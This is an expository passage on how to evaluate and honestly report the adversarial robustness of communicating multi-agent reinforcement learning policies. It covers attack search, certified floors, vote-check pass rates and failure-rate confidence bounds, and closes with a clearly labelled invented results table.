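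*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* set out a checklist in 2019, after researchers had quickly broken most of the defences proposed for image classifiers. Its main recommendation is that designers try as hard as they can to break their own defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes a popular response, a package called AutoAttack that combines four attacks, needs no tuning and automatically checks whether the search has finished. But AutoAttack makes small changes to images, so it does not cover a sender that replaces whole messages. For language models, Nasr and colleagues recommend testing with well-resourced attackers, including people, who adapt to the defence.

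*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) proposed a common procedure for comparing teams of trained agents, mainly to make results easier to reproduce. A test above the certified number needs further measurements because the result depends on the attacker as well as the team. The 2019 checklist comes with a warning that a useless defence could pass every item, so experimenters need to know what each measurement is for.

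### From no false messages to all eight

In the nine-agent food game, C should run from 0 to 8, with marks at the certified number (2 for the k = 2 policy) and at the information limit (3 if the messages are interchangeable). A low score means something different in each part of this range.

Up to C = 2, the experiment tests the proof and the code. If the certificate's conditions hold and a game still ends below the certified floor, either the proof or the code contains an error. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports this kind of check for image classifiers. Accuracy under attack was above certified accuracy at every attack size, which is reassuring, but a weak attack would also have produced that result.

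At C = 3, a bad score reflects a weakness of this particular policy, since a k = 1 policy could have been certified. Above C = 3, the messages alone cannot support a guarantee, so a good score must have another explanation. The agent's own sensors may be good enough to expose false messages, or the attack may be weak.

The last point, C = 8, is useful for checking the attack. An attacker that controls all eight messages can always send the same ones, so that they give the agent no information. The worst-case reward therefore cannot exceed the best reward possible without messages. If the measured reward at C = 8 is clearly above the fallback policy's reward, either the attack is too weak or the designers trained the fallback policy badly. The 2019 guidance includes a similar check for classifiers, whose accuracy should drop to random guessing once the attacker may change the image enough.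 The digit classifier that Sun and colleagues tested still performed well when six of its eight messages were random. A test with all eight random would have shown how much it needed the messages.

The experimenters also have to decide which senders lie. There are 56 ways to choose three senders from eight, and the choice matters if only the red agent has seen the blue food. If the threat model lets the attacker pick new messages at every step, the attacker in the experiment should be able to do so too.

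### Searching for the strongest attack

An attacker trained with two false messages may use a third one badly, so experimenters should train a new attack at every C and state how long they trained it. Sun and colleagues gave their attackers in the food game the same settings as the agents, which means 2 million steps if the attackers also trained for as long. To check whether that was enough, the 2019 guidance suggests doubling the effort and seeing whether the attack improves. Suppose that attackers trained for 2, 4, 8 and 16 million steps leave an agent with 83, 77, 74 and 74 points. Reporting only the first figure would overstate the agent's robustness by nine points.

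A search can also stop improving because it is stuck. The experimenters can start it from several random points, try different kinds of attack, and test it on a policy with a known weakness. The base policy that always takes the smaller of two suggested accelerations is a good candidate, because three false messages are enough to send it left at full speed. An attack that misses this weakness is unlikely to find subtler ones.

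Policies that draw a few pairs at random need another check, because random draws can hinder the search for an attack without making the policy safer. Experimenters can first fix the draw and confirm that the attack works, then restore the randomness and train the attack on many draws.

When the adversaries have few options, a computer can try every possible combination of messages. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), similarly found that exact methods are the best choice for small networks but too slow for large ones. If each of eight senders can send only four different messages, three adversaries have at most 56 × 4³ = 3,584 options at any one step. Trying them all shows how close the trained attack comes to the most damaging lie at that step, but not over the whole game, because the options multiply over 200 steps.

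An attacker who controls four messages can leave one unchanged, so experimenters should include the best attack for C = 3 among the candidates at C = 4, or start the new search from it. If the new attack leaves the agent with 78 points and the C = 3 attack leaves it with 74, the result at C = 4 is 74, and the search needs more work.

Standen and colleagues provide a real example, though they varied how often an attack struck rather than the number of adversaries. In their large traffic game, one attack struck when a car rated its best action most highly. It reduced the reward to −68.8 when it disturbed about a quarter of the steps, but only to −58.0 at half and −43.6 at three quarters. An attacker allowed to disturb three quarters of the steps could have stopped at a quarter, so the reward at three quarters should have been −68.8 or lower.

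When several attacks are available, averaging the scores for each attack separately can understate the harm they could do together. Suppose attack A leaves the agent with 10 points in one starting layout and 90 in another, while attack B does the reverse. Each averages 50, but an attacker that picks the more harmful one for each layout reduces the average to 10. The 2019 guidance recommends this case-by-case comparison. This comparison is fair only if the threat model lets the attacker recognise the layout. Experimenters should also choose the attacks on one set of games and measure the score on another, because picking the lowest of several noisy scores would otherwise exaggerate the harm.

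Even a careful search by the designers may miss something, so they should publish the code and the exact networks they tested. According to the 2019 guidance, the researchers who re-examined a group of 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.

### Four lines on one plot

The main result fits on one plot of reward against C with four lines: the certified floor, the attacked performance, the fallback performance and the attacked performance of an undefended policy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports three comparable figures for image classifiers, namely accuracy without an attack, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. It has no fallback figure because a classifier cannot ignore its image the way an agent can ignore its messages. Sun and colleagues plot reward against C and mark the average reward of an agent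 without communication. Their plots lack only the certified floor and the two limits.

The certified floor should stay on the plot above C = 2, where it drops to the lowest possible score, −300 in the food game. Readers can then see the range of scores below the attacked performance that nobody has ruled out. Below C = 2, a wide gap may only mean that the proof is loose. Li, Xie and Li found that certificates for large networks remained far below what attacks could achieve. Certificates that rely on random noise also depend on the number of samples. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* attributes part of its gap to using only 200 noisy copies of each input, and more copies would have raised the certified figure without any change to the classifier. The line's label should therefore include the method of proof and any sample size, and it should say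 so if the designers only estimated the floor from training games.

The undefended policy should be tested with its own attack, trained for as long as the attack on the defended one. An attack designed to win a vote among pairs may do little harm to a network that reads all eight messages at once, which would make the defence look less useful than it is. All four lines should use the same starting layouts, so that differences between them do not come from one policy having easier games.

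Suppose that under attack, the defended policy earns 36 points, the undefended policy earns 15, and an agent that ignores all messages earns 40. The defence more than doubles the score, but the agent would still do better by ignoring messages. An operator might keep the messages anyway if attacks are rare and the agent earns 90 with them when there is no attack. But under attack, the comparison with 15 is irrelevant, because nobody has to use the undefended policy.

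### How often the vote check passes

For policies that vote, experimenters should also record how many votes the winning move gets at every step and use these counts to calculate how often the vote check passes at each C.

Researchers should report both the share of steps that pass and the share of games in which every step passes, because the guarantee for total reward requires every step to pass. If 99% of steps pass and failures are independent, every step passes in only 13% of 200-step games. Sun and colleagues point out that designers can also run the check during training and train the agents to produce larger majorities.

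Making the check fail may not help an attack that is trained to reduce reward. If the agent ignores its messages after a failed check, a second attack should be trained specifically to cause failures. Otherwise the measured pass rate may be far higher than it would be against an attacker who targets the check.

In a simulation, the experimenters know which messages are false, so they can also count the steps at which a clean pair supported the chosen move. Suppose the check passes at 40% of steps. If a clean pair supported the move at 95% of steps, the check is very cautious against this attack. If the figure is 45%, the move had no such support at most of the steps where the check failed. For policies that use the median, the equivalent figure is the share of steps at which the action stays within the honest range.

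### Weak networks and rare failures

Because a few training runs may not include a weak network, experimenters should repeat the whole procedure, including the search for attacks, on as many networks as is practical. If none of five networks collapses, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 45% of networks trained the same way would collapse, since 0.55⁵ is about 5%. With ten networks and no collapses, the upper bound is 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 networks.

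A report should give every network's score, or at least the worst score alongside the average. The network with the best score may rank first only because the search missed a stronger attack, so an operator who deploys it should attack it again with more effort.

Li and colleagues limited extreme values in their analysis so that a few outliers would not dominate. That is reasonable for finding general trends, but an operator worried about failures needs to see the outliers. Li and colleagues also found that robustness could keep changing after performance without disturbances had settled. A result therefore applies only to the saved version of the network tested, and further training requires a new test.

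Averages over games can hide weaknesses too. Jung and Szyller gave false labels to 1% of a classifier's training images, choosing images they expected to be easy to attack. After training, they tried to push these images back to their original labels with small changes. With one common training method, this worked for 91% of the false labels the classifier had learned, while a standard attack succeeded on 37% of ordinary images. Overall accuracy under attack was about 50% with or without the false labels.

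Three training methods had similar attack success rates on ordinary images, between 35% and 39%, but their rates ranged from 64% to 91% on the difficult images. Jung and Szyller made those images fragile on purpose, so 91% is not a failure rate for real images. Testers of the food game could also report separate results for difficult layouts, such as those where only one sender has seen the food or where honest messages lead round both sides of the obstacle.

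Experiments often produce no failures at all, which still leaves room for a small failure rate. Suppose the experimenters count any game below 20 points as a collapse. They fix the attack, play 300 new, independent games at C = 3 and see no collapse. If the true rate of collapse is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when p is 0.99%, so they can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. With no collapses, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of games. A single collapse would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

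This bound applies only to that attack, that network and that mix of layouts. A different attack might cause a collapse every time, even if the agent survived many games against the first one. The games must also be independent. If the experimenters play ten layouts 30 times each, the 300 games may provide little more evidence than ten.

More games can reduce the bound, but slowly. It takes about 30,000 games without a collapse to bring it down to one in 10,000. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker looks for it deliberately. Once the bound is low enough for the operator, a stronger attack is usually a better use of computing time than more games against the old one.

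### An invented set of results

Suppose designers test a k = 2 policy for nine agents, scored from 0 to 100. They train ten networks, attack each one separately at every C for 16 million steps, and let every attacker copy the weaker attacks. An agent without messages earns 40 on average. They have proved a floor of 70 for all ten networks in games where the vote check passes at every step.

| C | Certified floor | Average under attack | Weakest network | Undefended average | Steps that pass the vote check |
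|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 90 | 87 | 93 | 100% |
| 1 | 70 | 88 | 84 | 71 | 100% |
| 2 (certified number) | 70 | 86 | 81 | 48 | 100% |
| 3 (information limit) | none | 74 | 47 | 33 | 71% |
| 4 | none | 52 | 31 | 22 | 38% |
| 5 | none | 36 | 22 | 15 | 12% |
| 8 | none | 24 | 13 | 9 | 0% |

*Invented results, for illustration only. The fallback performance is 40 at every C.*

At C = 3, doubling the attackers' training from 8 to 16 million steps did not change the average, and the check failed at least once in every game. The designers had chosen one network for deployment before the tests. It played 300 new games at C = 3 against the strongest attack they had found, and none ended below 20 points.

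The strongest claim these results support is proved for up to two false messages and measured for three. With up to two, no attack within the threat model can push a game below 70 points as long as the vote check passes throughout, which it did in every test. With three, no minimum above zero has been proved. The strongest attack found reduced the average score to 74 and the weakest network's score to 47, both above the fallback of 40. Under that attack, the chosen network collapses in fewer than about 1% of games, with 95% confidence.

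The designers' result is for one network against one attack. Writing that the policy "withstands three adversaries, with a failure rate below 1%" would extend it to all attacks and to every network trained in the same way, although the weakest of those networks averaged 27 points less than the group.

With five adversaries, the defended policy earns 36 points, which is more than the undefended policy's 15 but less than the 40 an agent would earn by ignoring its messages. Saying that the defence "remains effective with five adversaries" would therefore be misleading. Even at C = 4, where the average is 52, the weakest network earns only 31 and would do better by ignoring its messages.
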